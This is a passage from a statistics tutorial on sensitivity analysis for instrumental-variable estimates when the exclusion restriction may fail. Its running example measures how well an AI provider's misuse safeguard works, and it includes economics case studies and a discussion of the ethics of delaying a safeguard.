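In the running example, the point estimates range from −5 (95% interval −7.8 to −2.2) when γ is −3 to −11.7 (95% interval −14.5 to −8.9) when γ is +1. The union interval is therefore −14.5 to −2.2 per 10,000. Even if the rollout directly lowered misuse by as much as 3, the safeguard would still have reduced misuse.

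With one instrument, checking the two ends of the range is almost always enough, because the estimate changes linearly with the assumed direct effect. Clarke and Matta's Stata command, plausexog, checks only the two ends by default. With several instruments, the analyst needs a range for each one and should check a fine grid of combinations.

The union interval contains the true effect in at least 95% of samples if the true γ is in the range. The analyst doesn't need to decide which values in the range are more likely. The guarantee holds because one of the joined intervals uses the correct γ, and that interval alone contains the true effect in 95% of samples.

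In practice, the coverage is usually higher than 95%. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (Lee, 2026) studies a version of the union that also works with weak instruments. With a single instrument, it wrongly rejected the true effect in about 2.5% of simulated samples when γ was at the edge of the range, and almost never when γ was well inside it. The rate at the edge is about 2.5% rather than 5% because sampling error can push the true effect out of the interval on only one side. If the true γ in the running example were −3, the estimate that uses this value would lie 1.96 standard errors below the union's upper limit but more than six standard errors above its lower limit.

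An analyst who wants coverage closer to 95% can therefore use 1.645 standard errors at each end instead of 1.96, as long as the range is wide compared with the sampling error. This gives −14.0 to −2.6 in the running example.

The guarantee holds only if the assumed range contains the direct effect. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (Taylor and Wulff, 2026) extends these methods to a model for yes-or-no outcomes and tests the union interval in simulations with an assumed range of −0.3 to 0.3. The interval covered the true effect in every simulated sample when the direct effect was 0 or 0.2, and in none when it was 0.5.

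### Weighting the union by a prior

The union gives the ends of the range the same weight as the middle, even if the analyst considers them unlikely. The second method uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about γ before seeing the results. The confidence level can then be higher for likely values of γ than for unlikely ones, as long as the average level, weighted by the prior, is 95%.

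Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that γ is between −2 and 0, and puts the other 10% on the rest of the range from −3 to +1. The analyst can, for example, use a 97% interval for each value of γ between −2 and 0 and a 77% interval for each of the other values, because 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. Joining these intervals gives −13.4 to −3.3, about 2 per 10,000 narrower than the plain union.

The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. The interval has at least 95% coverage on average over the values of γ that the prior allows, but coverage can be lower for a particular value. If γ is −3, this interval covers the true effect about 88% of the time. An analyst who considers −3 unlikely may accept this lower coverage, but a sceptical reader might not.

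### The local-to-zero interval

The third method treats the direct effect as a second source of random error and adds it to the sampling error. When the prior is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Ω, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the expected bias from the Wald ratio: β̂ = (ρ − μ)/π.
2. Add the two variances: se² = [se(ρ)² + Ω]/π².
3. Report β̂ ± 1.96 × se.

A provider that expects its warning email to have a small deterrent effect might choose γ ~ N(−1, 1²), which puts about 95% of the probability between −3 and +1. The estimate is then (−6 + 1)/0.60 = −8.3. The standard error is the square root of (0.86² + 1²)/0.60², or 2.20, so the interval is −12.6 to −4.0.

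The method is named for its assumption that γ shrinks towards zero at the same rate as the sampling error as the sample grows, so that neither error dominates the other. The assumption is not literally true, since a warning email's deterrent effect does not shrink when the provider has more accounts. But in a linear model with a normal prior, it makes little practical difference, because two independent normal errors add up in the same way whatever their sizes.

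For other priors, the analyst can set the limits by simulation. Clarke and Matta's command draws 5,000 values of the combined error by default and uses their quantiles. If every value of γ from −3 to +1 is equally likely, the interval is −12.8 to −3.8. The union interval for the same range is wider, −14.5 to −2.2, because it allows for γ being at the end of the range in every sample.

A local-to-zero interval can be wider than a union of confidence intervals. In one of Clarke and Matta's simulated datasets, the true effect was 3 and the direct effect, γ, was 0.1. The union that allowed γ from 0 to 0.2 ran from 2.75 to 3.28, while the local-to-zero interval, using a normal prior for γ with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, ran from 2.68 to 3.36. It was wider because the prior put about a third of its probability on values of γ outside 0 to 0.2.

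The 95% coverage is again an average over the prior. In the running example, the interval covers the true effect 99.7% of the time if γ is −1, but only 75% of the time if γ is −3. An overconfident prior lowers the average. If the direct effect varies around −1 with a standard deviation of 2, but the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 1, average coverage falls to 76%. As the sample grows, it falls further, toward a limit of 67% by Taylor and Wulff's formula. More data makes coverage worse because it shrinks the interval's allowance for sampling error, which had partly made up for the overconfident prior.

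### The full Bayesian analysis

The fourth method requires a prior for every unknown in the model, including the first stage, the distribution of the errors and β. The analyst combines these priors with the data to get a posterior distribution, and can then state probabilities for the effect directly, such as a 97% probability that the safeguard reduces misuse by at least 3 per 10,000. These probabilities depend on the priors, and an interval taken from the posterior is not guaranteed to cover the true effect in a given share of repeated samples.

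If the analyst uses the same normal prior for γ and has almost no prior opinion about β, the result is nearly the same as the local-to-zero interval. The extra work is more useful when the analyst's beliefs about the two effects are connected. Conley and colleagues consider a prior in which the likely size of γ scales with β. For example, γ might have a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 × β, so the direct effect is probably no more than a fifth of the safeguard's effect.

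This prior affects the estimates differently from a fixed range. If γ is k times β, then ρ = (π + k)β, so β = ρ/(π + k). With k = 0.2, the safeguard's effect is −6/0.80 = −7.5 and the direct effect is −1.5. With k = −0.2, the safeguard's effect is −6/0.40 = −15 and the direct effect is +3. The possible estimates are asymmetric around −10, and none is close to zero. An analyst who uses this prior largely assumes that the safeguard's effect has the same sign as the rollout's. That may be reasonable for a short notice about a powerful classifier, but it is a poor assumption if the classifier might not work at all.

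The priors for the other unknowns can also affect the answer. Primiceri (2025) finds that a flat prior on the first-stage coefficients, which looks neutral, overstates the instrument's strength. The resulting intervals are unreliable when the instrument is weak. This is unlikely to matter with a first stage as strong as 0.60 and two million accounts.

### Breakdown values

A breakdown value is the smallest direct effect that would overturn a stated conclusion. To find it, the analyst starts from the conclusion and works back to γ, rather than starting from a range of γ values.

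Two conclusions matter in most studies. One is that the safeguard's effect has a particular sign, and the other is that the effect is statistically significant, meaning that the 95% interval excludes zero. For a negative ρ, the breakdown values are:

- **Sign:** γ = ρ = −6
- **Significance:** γ = ρ + 1.96 × se(ρ) = −6 + 1.7 = −4.3

So a direct effect of −4.3 would be enough to make the result insignificant, and one of −6 would explain the whole difference between the halves.

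Neither formula includes the first stage, because dividing by π rescales the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, as it does for the ordinary Wald ratio. If coverage differed between the halves by only 30 percentage points and ρ were still −6, the Wald ratio would be −20 instead of −10. The safeguard would look twice as effective, but direct effects of −4.3 and −6 would still be enough to overturn the two conclusions. Taylor and Wulff conclude that, with one instrument and a linear model, a sensitivity analysis of the sign adds nothing to a table that already reports the reduced form.

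Breakdown values depend on π when the conclusion compares the effect with a number other than zero. If the classifier is worth using only when it lowers compliers' misuse by at least 5, the breakdown value for the point estimate is −6 + 0.60 × 5 = −3. For the whole 95% interval to stay below −5, the direct effect must be weaker than −1.3. These values are much closer to zero than −6 and −4.3, the corresponding values for concluding that the classifier lowers misuse at all, so a provider should calculate the breakdown value for the decision it faces.

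Taylor and Wulff calculated breakdown values for three published studies. The first used a Catholic family background as an instrument for attending a Catholic high school, and the second used having two children of the same sex as an instrument for having a third. The third study used distance from the academies of the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi as an instrument for the strength of Confucian clans. The table gives their linear estimates, all in percentage points, and omits the signs of the breakdown values.

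| Outcome | Estimated effect | Significance lost at | Sign lost at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school | +15.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Mother working for pay | −11.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Borrowing from a bank | −3.9 | 0.7 | 4.4 |

The estimate for mothers' employment is large, but a direct effect of less than one percentage point would account for all of it. This is because having two children of the same sex raises the chance of having a third by only about 6 points, so the estimate divides a tiny reduced form by a small first stage. The estimate for bank borrowing is much smaller. Its sign is the hardest of the three to reverse, but a weak direct effect would make the estimate statistically insignificant.

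The gap between the two breakdown values depends on how precise the estimate is. The value for significance equals the value for the sign multiplied by (1 − 1.96/|t|), where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. This fraction is roughly 15% in the bank study, where t is about 2.3, and 72% in the running example, where t is about 7. A much larger rollout in the running example would bring the value for significance closer to the value for the sign, −6, but never past it.

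### Retirement plans, margarine and schooling

Conley and colleagues tried their methods on three questions from economics. The first was how much participating in a 401(k), a tax-favoured retirement plan offered by US employers, adds to a household's financial assets. Workers who like to save are more likely to participate, so the instrument was eligibility, which depends on whether the employer offers a plan. But people who like to save may also look for employers that offer one, so eligible households might have more assets even if nobody participated.

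The data covered 9,915 households. If eligibility has no direct effect, the 95% interval for the effect of participation is about $9,500 to $17,000. Allowing a direct effect between zero and $4,000 widens this to $3,700 to $17,000. The upper limit stays the same because it comes from a direct effect of zero (γ = 0), which is still in the range. The lower limit falls by $5,800, which implies a first stage of about 4,000/5,800 = 0.69. The lower limit would reach zero only if the direct effect could be as large as about $6,600. The conclusion that participation raises assets therefore holds even if the exclusion restriction fails fairly seriously, although the size of the increase is much less certain.

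The second question was how strongly demand for margarine responds to its price. Shops may change their prices in response to demand, so the analysis used wholesale prices as an instrument for retail prices. Wholesale prices could have a direct effect on demand if, for example, manufacturers cut them during advertising campaigns. As with the 401(k) plans, the results remained informative even when Conley and colleagues relaxed the exclusion restriction substantially.

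The third question, how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings, had no informative answer. The data covered 329,509 men and came from a well-known study by the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger. The instrument was the quarter of the year in which a man was born. Pupils born early in the year reached the legal school-leaving age earlier in their education, so some left with less schooling. In a simple comparison, men born in the first quarter had about 0.11 years less schooling than other men and earned about 1.1% less, which suggests that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10%.

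A direct effect of just 1.1% of earnings would remove the whole result, and there are reasons to expect some direct effect. Clarke and Matta cite later research showing that season of birth is related to mothers' characteristics in the United States. They also note that Conley and colleagues based their prior for the direct effect on a rough calculation by three critics of the original study.

Lee reanalyzed two of these datasets and found similar results. For 401(k) plans, intervals designed for weak instruments were almost the same as the ordinary union. For a version of the schooling study with many instruments, they were much wider than the ordinary union and grew faster as Lee allowed larger direct effects, so the ordinary union probably understates the uncertainty there.

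The large sample in the schooling example did not make up for an instrument that barely changed the treatment. A safeguard rollout is usually more like the 401(k) case, with a strong first stage but a doubtful exclusion restriction.

### A strong instrument or a credible one

Because the bias is γ/π, a given direct effect biases the estimate less when the instrument is strong. Conley and colleagues give this as a motivation for their methods, in a passage that the economist Bellemare quotes. Researchers often have to choose between a strong instrument that may have a direct effect and a weaker one that probably doesn't, and the methods let them compare the two.

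In the 401(k) example, allowing for a direct effect of up to $4,000 widens the interval from $7,500 to $13,300, a factor of 1.8. If another instrument had no direct effect and an equally precise reduced form in a sample of the same size, its first stage would have to be about 0.69/1.8, or 0.39, to produce an interval as narrow as $13,300. If it changed participation by less than that, eligibility would be the more informative instrument despite its possible direct effect.

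A provider may face the same choice. It could use the full rollout, with a first stage of 0.60 and a direct effect somewhere between −3 and +1. Or it could switch the safeguard on silently, with no notice or bundled update, for a small random share of accounts in one half. If this changed coverage by 5 percentage points, the interval would be the estimate plus or minus 34 per 10,000, which is almost useless when the misuse rate is 40. The silent version would need a first stage of about 0.27 to match the union interval from the full rollout. Silent activation on that scale may well be possible, in which case removing the direct effect would be better than allowing for it.

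A weak instrument also needs to be much more credible than a strong one. If the first stage is 0.05, a direct effect of −0.5 would create a bias of −10, as large as the effect the provider is trying to measure. The bias would be about −0.8 if the first stage were 0.60.

Kraay, in *Instrumental variables regressions with honestly uncertain exclusion restrictions*, adds a qualification. Moderate doubt about exclusion can make an estimate much less precise, and the loss is relatively greater when the estimate looked precise to begin with, as it does with large samples or strong instruments. The running example shows the effect of sample size:

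| Accounts | Width of interval if γ = 0 | Width if γ ~ N(−1, 1²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| 20 million | 1.8 | 6.8 |

With two million accounts, doubt about the direct effect makes the interval about one and a half times as wide. With twenty million, it makes the interval almost four times as wide, because the extra data removes most of the sampling error but doesn't reduce the doubt. With that many accounts, learning more about the warning email would narrow the interval much more than adding accounts. Instrument strength doesn't change these ratios when the analyst states the direct effect per reached account, as here, because π divides both sources of error. A stronger instrument still makes both intervals narrower.

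### Does the answer just depend on the range?

An obvious objection is that the analyst can get almost any answer by choosing the range. Bellemare warns that the method can involve "a certain amount of arbitrary decisions" about prior information, and that it will never turn a bad instrument into a good one. The union intervals in the running example do change considerably:

| Range for γ | Union interval for β |
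|---|---|
| 0 only | −12.8 to −7.2 |
| −1 to +1 | −14.5 to −5.5 |
| −3 to +1 | −14.5 to −2.2 |
| −5 to +1 | −14.5 to +1.1 |

A provider that wanted to advertise its safeguard could choose the second row, while a critic could insist on the fourth, and the logs would not show which of them was right. Lee shows that with one instrument the data cannot rule out any range, because for any γ there is some β that fits. With several instruments, the data can rule out a range if it is so narrow that no single effect fits all the instruments.

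But the ordinary Wald ratio also assumes a range for the direct effect. It uses the first row, which is the most extreme choice, and many studies adopt it without giving a reason. With the other methods, the analyst must state the assumption, so others can debate whether a warning email could plausibly deter 3 in every 10,000 accounts. People who know how users react to such emails can judge that claim without knowing about instrumental variables.

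Reporting the breakdown values alongside the interval leaves less of the choice to the analyst. A reader who thinks the email lowered misuse by at most 2 can see that the safeguard's effect is still negative and significant, while one who thinks the email could have lowered it by 5 can see that the safeguard's effect is no longer significant. They can agree on what follows from each view even if they still disagree about the email. If nobody can rule out a direct effect of −6, the study has not shown that the safeguard works, whatever method the analyst chooses.

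Providers can also guard against picking a convenient range by committing to one in writing before anyone compares misuse in the two halves. A range based on data is more persuasive still. For example, van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) estimate the direct effect in a group whose treatment the instrument does not change.

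## Finding a credible range for the direct effect

An analyst can estimate the direct effect, γ, from data if the rollout reaches some accounts whose safeguard coverage it cannot change. A randomised group that gets the notice without the safeguard is better because the estimate then needs fewer assumptions. An analyst with neither has to rely on comparisons with measured variables or on the judgement of people who know the product.

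### Accounts whose coverage the rollout cannot change

If the first stage is zero for some group, ρ = πβ + γ becomes ρ = γ, so the group's reduced form measures the direct effect alone. Economists have often used such groups for a pass-or-fail test of an instrument. Bound and Jaeger, for example, studied men born in the nineteenth century, whom compulsory schooling laws did not affect. These men's earnings still varied with quarter of birth, Angrist and Krueger's instrument for schooling, which suggested that the instrument had a direct effect. Researchers who found a direct effect this way usually had to abandon the instrument.

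*Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) uses the test to correct the estimate rather than abandon it. It estimates the direct effect, γ, in the zero-first-stage group and uses the result as the mean of the prior in Conley and colleagues' local-to-zero interval. Angrist and Krueger made a similar correction in 1994 but did not allow for uncertainty in the direct effect.

Suppose the provider in the running example has another 400,000 accounts, outside the original two million, on an older interface that it no longer updates. The safeguard cannot run there, and customers cannot upgrade. The provider sends the rollout notice to a random half of these accounts. In the study week, the misuse rate is 39.5 per 10,000 in the half that got the notice and 41 in the other half, so the estimate of γ is −1.5 with a standard error of 2.0. The corrected effect of the safeguard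 is then:

β̂ = (−6 + 1.5)/0.60 = −7.5

se = √(0.86² + 2.0²)/0.60 = 3.6

The 95% interval is −14.6 to −0.4 per 10,000, which barely excludes zero. It is two and a half times as wide as the ordinary Wald interval because the older-interface group is small and gives an imprecise estimate of γ.

The interval for γ is −5.4 to +2.4, so the group provides no clear evidence of a direct effect. But the data are also compatible with a direct effect of −5, which would explain most of the difference between the halves. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that exclusion holds and go back to the original interval of −12.8 to −7.2.

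### An error in the printed formula

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's printed formula adds the correction γ/π to the two-stage least squares estimate, but it should subtract it. In Conley and colleagues' formula, the estimate is centred on the true effect plus the bias, so subtracting the bias recovers the true effect. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's results table subtracts it. Adding it in the running example would give −10 − 2.5 = −12.5, which would attribute the notice's effect to the safeguard twice.

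Checking software output by hand is also worthwhile. *Tutorial for IV (STATA)* (Liu and Xu, 2023) applies the method to a study of whether self-government in the Middle Ages left Italian cities with more nonprofit organisations today. The instrument is whether a city was the seat of a bishop. Southern cities serve as the zero-first-stage group because the free-city experience was arguably irrelevant there. The estimated direct effect among them is 0.178, with a standard error of 0.137.

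The software lowers the estimated effect of self-government from 4.21 (standard error 0.67) to 3.35 (0.94). But with the tutorial's first stage of 0.383, the correction should give 4.21 − 0.178/0.383 = 3.74, with a standard error of 0.76. The software's figures correspond to a first stage of about 0.21, possibly because the command did not apply the population weights when it calculated the correction. Both corrected estimates are clearly positive.

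### Catholic schools and Dutch mothers

Van Kippersluis and Rietveld's first example is the effect of attending a Catholic high school in the United States, with a Catholic family background as the instrument. Their zero-first-stage group is pupils who were in public schools in eighth grade, at about age 13. Hardly any of them went on to a Catholic high school, and a Catholic background raised their chance of doing so by only 0.9 percentage points, compared with 14.9 points in the full sample.

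| Outcome | Direct effect in public-school group | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduating from high school | 0.036 (0.008) | 0.251 (0.045) | 0.012 (0.045) |
| Attending college | 0.052 (0.011) | 0.408 (0.068) | 0.059 (0.068) |
| Twelfth-grade maths score | 0.554 (0.168) | 3.745 (0.922) | 0.225 (0.922) |
| Twelfth-grade reading score | −0.042 (0.216) | 0.160 (1.160) | 0.425 (1.160) |

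The original estimate implies that Catholic high schools raise graduation by 25 percentage points. After the correction, the estimate is about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A direct effect of only 3.6 points makes this large a difference because the calculation divides it by a first stage of 0.149.

The corrected figures depend on a doubtful choice of group. Catholic families are probably more likely to choose a Catholic school before eighth grade, so the instrument may affect who is in the public-school group. The college results suggest that it does. Pupils with a Catholic background are 5.2 points more likely to attend college in the public-school group and 1.8 points less likely among the rest, yet the difference in the full sample is 6.1 points, higher than in either group. If the direct effect were 5.2 points in both groups, Catholic high schools would lower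 college attendance among the remaining pupils by (1.8 + 5.2)/0.44, or 16 points, whereas the corrected estimate for the full sample is a 6-point increase. The example shows convincingly that a direct effect could explain the original results, but it doesn't establish the true effect of Catholic schools.

The second example estimates how having more children affects mothers' work, using data on all 2,008,896 Dutch mothers aged 25 to 65 with at least two children. The instrument is whether the first two children were both boys, which raises the average number of children by 0.065. The zero-first-stage group is 22,548 mothers born in countries with a strong preference for sons. Having two boys first did not significantly change how many children these mothers had.

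The direct effect on employment in this group is 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. Correcting for this direct effect changes the estimated effect of another child on employment from −2.9 to −4.9 points. The estimated effect on hours worked shrinks from roughly −24% to −6% and is no longer significant. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld regard the insignificant direct effects as consistent with exclusion, but the group is too small to provide much evidence about it.

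### Sampling error in the estimated direct effect

The Dutch results look more precise than they are because of the variance that van Kippersluis and Rietveld suggest for γ. Their rule of thumb is:

Ω = (0.125 × √(S₀² + S₁²))²

Here S₀ is the standard error of the reduced form in the zero-first-stage group, and S₁ is the standard error in the rest of the sample. The rule adapts advice by Imbens and Rubin on how similar two groups should be. It allows for a modest difference between the zero-first-stage group's direct effect and everyone else's, but it leaves out most of the sampling error in γ.

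In the running example, the rule gives γ a standard deviation of 0.27, although its standard error is 2.0. The resulting interval for the safeguard's effect is −10.4 to −4.6, less than half as wide as the interval that includes the sampling error. The rule's variance exceeds the sampling variance only if S₁ is almost eight times S₀, which would require a zero-first-stage group about 63 times as large as the rest of the sample.

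For Dutch mothers' employment, the rule gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points for the corrected effect. Including the sampling error of γ raises it to about 12 points, because the calculation divides 0.8 by 0.065. The interval then runs from about −29 to +19 points, so we can learn almost nothing from the corrected estimate about the effect of another child.

Liu and Xu use the sampling variance of γ, which is a better default. An analyst who also doubts that the direct effect is the same in both groups should add a second variance for the possible difference between them. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1 per 10,000, the interval in the running example becomes −15.3 to +0.3. Unlike the rule of thumb, this second variance does not shrink as the samples grow.

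Adding the variance of γ to the variance of ρ is correct when the two estimates come from separate accounts. In the Catholic-school and Dutch examples, the zero-first-stage group is part of the full sample, so the two estimates share some chance errors, and adding the variances usually overstates the uncertainty. The provider avoids this problem because its older-interface accounts are outside the original two million.

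### Why the group must not depend on people's choices

The method requires that neither the instrument nor the outcome determines who belongs to the group. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld consider the method most credible when the first stage is zero by construction. In an earlier study, they used genetic variants as instruments for prostate cancer, so women were a natural zero-first-stage group. Accounts on an interface that cannot run the safeguard are a similar group.

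*Moving Away from the Joneses to Move Ahead* (2021) estimates how migration affects spending on visible goods, with migration networks as the instrument. It measures the networks' direct effect on spending among people who did not migrate, which is a more doubtful group to use. If a strong network leads some people to leave, those who stay in well-connected places will differ from those who stay elsewhere, so comparing them could show a direct effect even if there is none.

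A provider would make the same mistake if it estimated the direct effect by comparing uncovered accounts in the two halves of the running example. The direct effect is zero under the original hidden rates, but these accounts have a misuse rate of 26 in the reached half and 30 in the unreached half. The rates differ because the uncovered accounts in the unreached half include compliers, who have a higher misuse rate than never-takers. Using the difference of −4 as γ would shrink the estimated effect of the safeguard from −10 to −3.3.

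The analyst should therefore define the group by something recorded before the rollout, such as the interface version, and must also check that coverage is the same in both halves of the group. Choosing groups because their estimated first stage is near zero is riskier. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld dropped five countries, including Turkey and Vietnam, from the Dutch group after finding a significant first stage among mothers born there. Some of the remaining countries may have passed this check only because they had few mothers in the data.

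### Is the direct effect the same elsewhere?

The correction also assumes that, on average, the notice affects the older-interface accounts as much as it affects the main accounts. No test on the older-interface accounts alone can confirm this. Many of them might belong to companies whose software runs unattended, so nobody who could misuse the system reads the notice. Users of the older interface might also discover that nothing has changed for them and start to ignore the notice. The table shows how the estimate changes if the notice has a different effect on the main accounts.

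| Direct effect on main accounts, relative to older-interface accounts | γ | Safeguard's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | −0.75 | −8.75 |
| The same | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Twice as large | −3 | −5 |
| Four times as large | −6 | 0 |

Imbens recommends judging exclusion separately for always-takers and never-takers, because the reasons for a direct effect can differ between them. In the flu experiment, patients who would have been vaccinated anyway might have benefited from other precautions their doctors took after the letter, while exclusion could be more reasonable for patients who would never have been vaccinated. A zero-first-stage group whose accounts can never have the safeguard resembles never-takers, so it provides little information about how always-takers react. Always-takers have by far the highest misuse rate in the running example.

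The estimate from the older-interface accounts also covers only the parts of the rollout that reach them. If both groups get the notice but only the main accounts get a new model, the estimate of −1.5 leaves out the new model's effect. The analyst then needs a separate range for that effect and should add its uncertainty.

### When the rollout changes coverage in every group

Sometimes no group has a first stage of exactly zero, but the rollout changes coverage much more in some groups than in others. *Detecting and correcting for bias in Mendelian randomization analyses using Gene-by-Environment interactions* (Spiller, Slichter and colleagues, 2018) developed a method for this situation in genetics. The method estimates the first stage and the reduced form in each group, then fits a line through the pairs of estimates. The slope is β, and the intercept, where the first stage would be zero,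 is γ.

The running example's rollout raises coverage by 30 percentage points among new accounts and by 67.5 points among older ones. Suppose it lowers misuse by 3.75 per 10,000 among new accounts and by 6.56 among older ones, which averages −6 over all accounts. Then:

β = (−6.56 + 3.75)/(0.675 − 0.30) = −7.5

γ = −3.75 + 0.30 × 7.5 = −1.5

These estimates match those from the older-interface accounts but are less precise, because extrapolating the line well beyond the two groups to a first stage of zero magnifies sampling error. If both kinds of account have misuse rates near 40, the standard error of γ is about 3.6 and the interval for β is roughly −19 to +4.

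The two-group calculation also assumes that β and γ are the same in both groups. Spiller and colleagues show that if the direct effect varies with the first stage, the bias is the change in the direct effect divided by the change in the first stage. If the notice directly lowers misuse by 1 more among older accounts than among new ones, the slope is wrong by −1/0.375, or −2.7. They recommend the method as one of several sensitivity analyses.

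### A group that gets the notice without the safeguard

*How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which replicates 70 instrumental-variable designs, points out that experimenters can test for direct effects through randomisation at the design stage. A provider planning a safeguard rollout can do this by randomly assigning some accounts to get the notice but not the safeguard.

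Suppose the provider has three million accounts and assigns one million to each arm:

| Arm | Coverage | Misuse rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40 |
| Notice only | 10% | 38.5 |
| Notice and safeguard | 70% | 34 |

The difference between the first two arms is γ, or −1.5. The difference between the last two is −4.5, and dividing it by the coverage difference of 0.60 gives the safeguard's effect:

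β = (34 − 38.5)/0.60 = −7.5 per 10,000

The 95% interval is −10.3 to −4.7. The estimate matches the one from the older-interface accounts, but the interval is much narrower because the calculation compares two large arms directly, without a separate estimate of γ. The calculation also doesn't require the notice to affect every kind of account equally, because random assignment puts the same mix of accounts in both arms.

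A provider that only wants to know the safeguard's effect can leave out the arm that gets nothing. It could send the notice to all two million accounts in the original example and switch on the safeguard for half of them. The interval would be just as narrow as with three arms. The arm that gets nothing helps show whether the notice alone reduces misuse, which is useful to know because a notice is much cheaper than a classifier.

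The two remaining arms must be identical except for the safeguard, with the same notice date, model version, detector and enforcement rules. If the provider bundles a stricter model with the safeguard, the notice-only arm should get that model too. The notice must also be true for people who do not yet have the safeguard. "We are introducing new safeguards over the coming weeks" would be accurate in both arms, but "your account is now protected" would be false in the notice-only arm.

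This design measures the safeguard's effect on people who have received the notice. The effect could differ without the notice, for example because the notice may already have deterred the people a refusal would have stopped most easily. Adding an arm that gets the safeguard without the notice would show whether the safeguard's effect depends on the notice.

### The ethics of delaying a safeguard

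In the notice-only arm, the provider withholds a safeguard it could have switched on. In the example, this means 4.5 more misusing accounts per 10,000 during the study week, or 450 in an arm of one million. The people harmed may be targets of scams or harassment who do not use the system, so the account holders' consent would not by itself justify the experiment.

The case for delay is strongest when the provider does not know whether the safeguard works and cannot switch it on everywhere at once. If a cautious rollout would take two weeks anyway, choosing the order at random adds no delay overall. The comparison can also prevent later harm by showing that an ineffective classifier needs replacing, or that a useful one's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. These arguments are much weaker if the provider already has good evidence that the safeguard works, or holds it back for months just to get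 a narrower interval.

The provider can reduce the harm by making the notice-only arm smaller:

| Accounts in notice-only arm | Additional misusing accounts in the week | 95% interval for the safeguard's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 450 | −10.3 to −4.7 |
| 250,000 | about 110 | −12.0 to −3.0 |

The smaller arm has a quarter of the additional misuse, but the interval is only 1.6 times as wide. The provider should also set an end date in advance and agree on a level of harm at which it will switch the safeguard on early.

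Some safeguards should not be part of such an experiment. A single successful attempt to get help with a biological weapon could do enormous harm, and misuse this rare would hardly affect the estimate. The provider can keep the classifiers for such requests on for everyone and delay only those for more common, less severe misuse. The results would then apply only to that kind of misuse.

### Benchmarking against measured variables

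An analyst who can't measure the direct effect may still be able to say how it would compare with variables in the data. Cinelli and Hazlett propose two statistics for this in *An Omitted Variable Bias Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Instrumental Variables* (2025). Both concern omitted variables, which may be confounders of the instrument or side effects through which the instrument changes the outcome.

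- The **robustness value** is the share of the remaining variation in both the instrument and the outcome that omitted variables would have to explain to make the estimate statistically insignificant.
- The **extreme robustness value** is the share of the instrument's variation that they would have to explain if they could account for all the remaining variation in the outcome.

"Remaining" means after adjusting for the measured variables. With a strong first stage, both statistics for an effect of zero depend only on the reduced form. If t is its estimate divided by its standard error and n is roughly the number of observations, let f = |t|/√n, c = 1.96/√n and g = f − c. When the estimate is significant, the formulas in ordinary cases are:

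robustness value = ½ × (√(g⁴ + 4g²) − g²)

extreme robustness value = (f² − c²)/(1 + f²)

#### An example from research on schooling

Cinelli and Hazlett reanalyse David Card's 1993 study of how schooling affected the earnings of 3,010 American men. The instrument was whether a man grew up near a four-year college. Those who did had 0.32 more years of schooling and earned 4.2% more, which implies that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 13.2% (95% interval 2.5% to 28.5%). An ordinary regression gives 7.5%.

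The robustness value is 0.67%, and the extreme robustness value is 0.05%. To judge whether 0.67% is a lot, Cinelli and Hazlett compare it with measured variables. Living in a metropolitan area explains about 0.6% of the remaining variation in the instrument and 2% of that in earnings. An omitted variable this strong would widen the interval to between −2% and 40%, making the result insignificant. An omitted variable as strong as race would have almost the same effect.

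The guide to the accompanying software, iv.sensemakr, notes that such variables are easy to imagine, for example parental income and more detailed geography. The study is therefore weak evidence about schooling, even though its original estimate was statistically significant.

#### What the statistics mean for a rollout

In the running example, t is about 7 and there are two million accounts, so the robustness value is 0.35% and the extreme robustness value is about 0.002%. Explaining even 0.35% of the variation in misuse would take a strong predictor, because most variation in a rare outcome is unpredictable. A trait shared by half the accounts would explain that much only if almost all misuse occurred in that half, with rates of about 73 per 10,000 there and 1 per 10,000 in the other half.

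Larger samples also require larger t-statistics to withstand the same omitted variables. Suppose omitted variables explain 1% of the variation in both the instrument and the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett calculate that a result then needs a t-statistic of at least 2.3 to remain significant with 1,000 observations, and at least 12 with a million, compared with the conventional threshold of 1.96. They do not propose a universal threshold for a good robustness value, because what counts as plausible depends on the subject and the study design.

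Benchmarking is most useful when the provider did not randomize the rollout. If the safeguard reached some regions first, for example, the analyst can ask whether an unmeasured difference between regions as strong as account age would overturn the result. In a random rollout, account age and other traits set before the rollout are almost unrelated to the instrument, so using them as benchmarks would make the result look robust however strongly the notice affected misuse. A better benchmark would be something the rollout can change, such as the number of conversations per account.

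The method does not work for a notice that goes to every reached account and nobody else. Receiving the notice is then identical to being reached, and Cinelli and Hazlett's formulas assume that an omitted variable is not a perfect copy of the instrument. Stating a range for γ is simpler in this case. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* extends the approach with a "total robustness value", which helps researchers compare an instrumental-variable estimate with one that adjusts only for measured confounders.

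### Building a range from what people know

Experts usually find it easier to judge the steps by which a rollout could affect misuse than to guess γ directly. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) recommends checking whether the instrument changes any of these steps that the analyst can measure. For example, an analyst worried that the rollout also made enforcement stricter can compare ban rates in the two halves.

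For a notice, the share of accounts that open it can help set a limit. Suppose 20% of reached accounts open it, and these accounts would otherwise have a misuse rate of 40 per 10,000. They then contribute 8 misusing accounts per 10,000 reached. For γ to be −6, the notice would have to stop three quarters of those 8. An expert who believes a warning stops at most a quarter should put the limit at −2. This calculation assumes the notice affects only people who open it, and the range would need to be wider if likely misusers open such notices more often.

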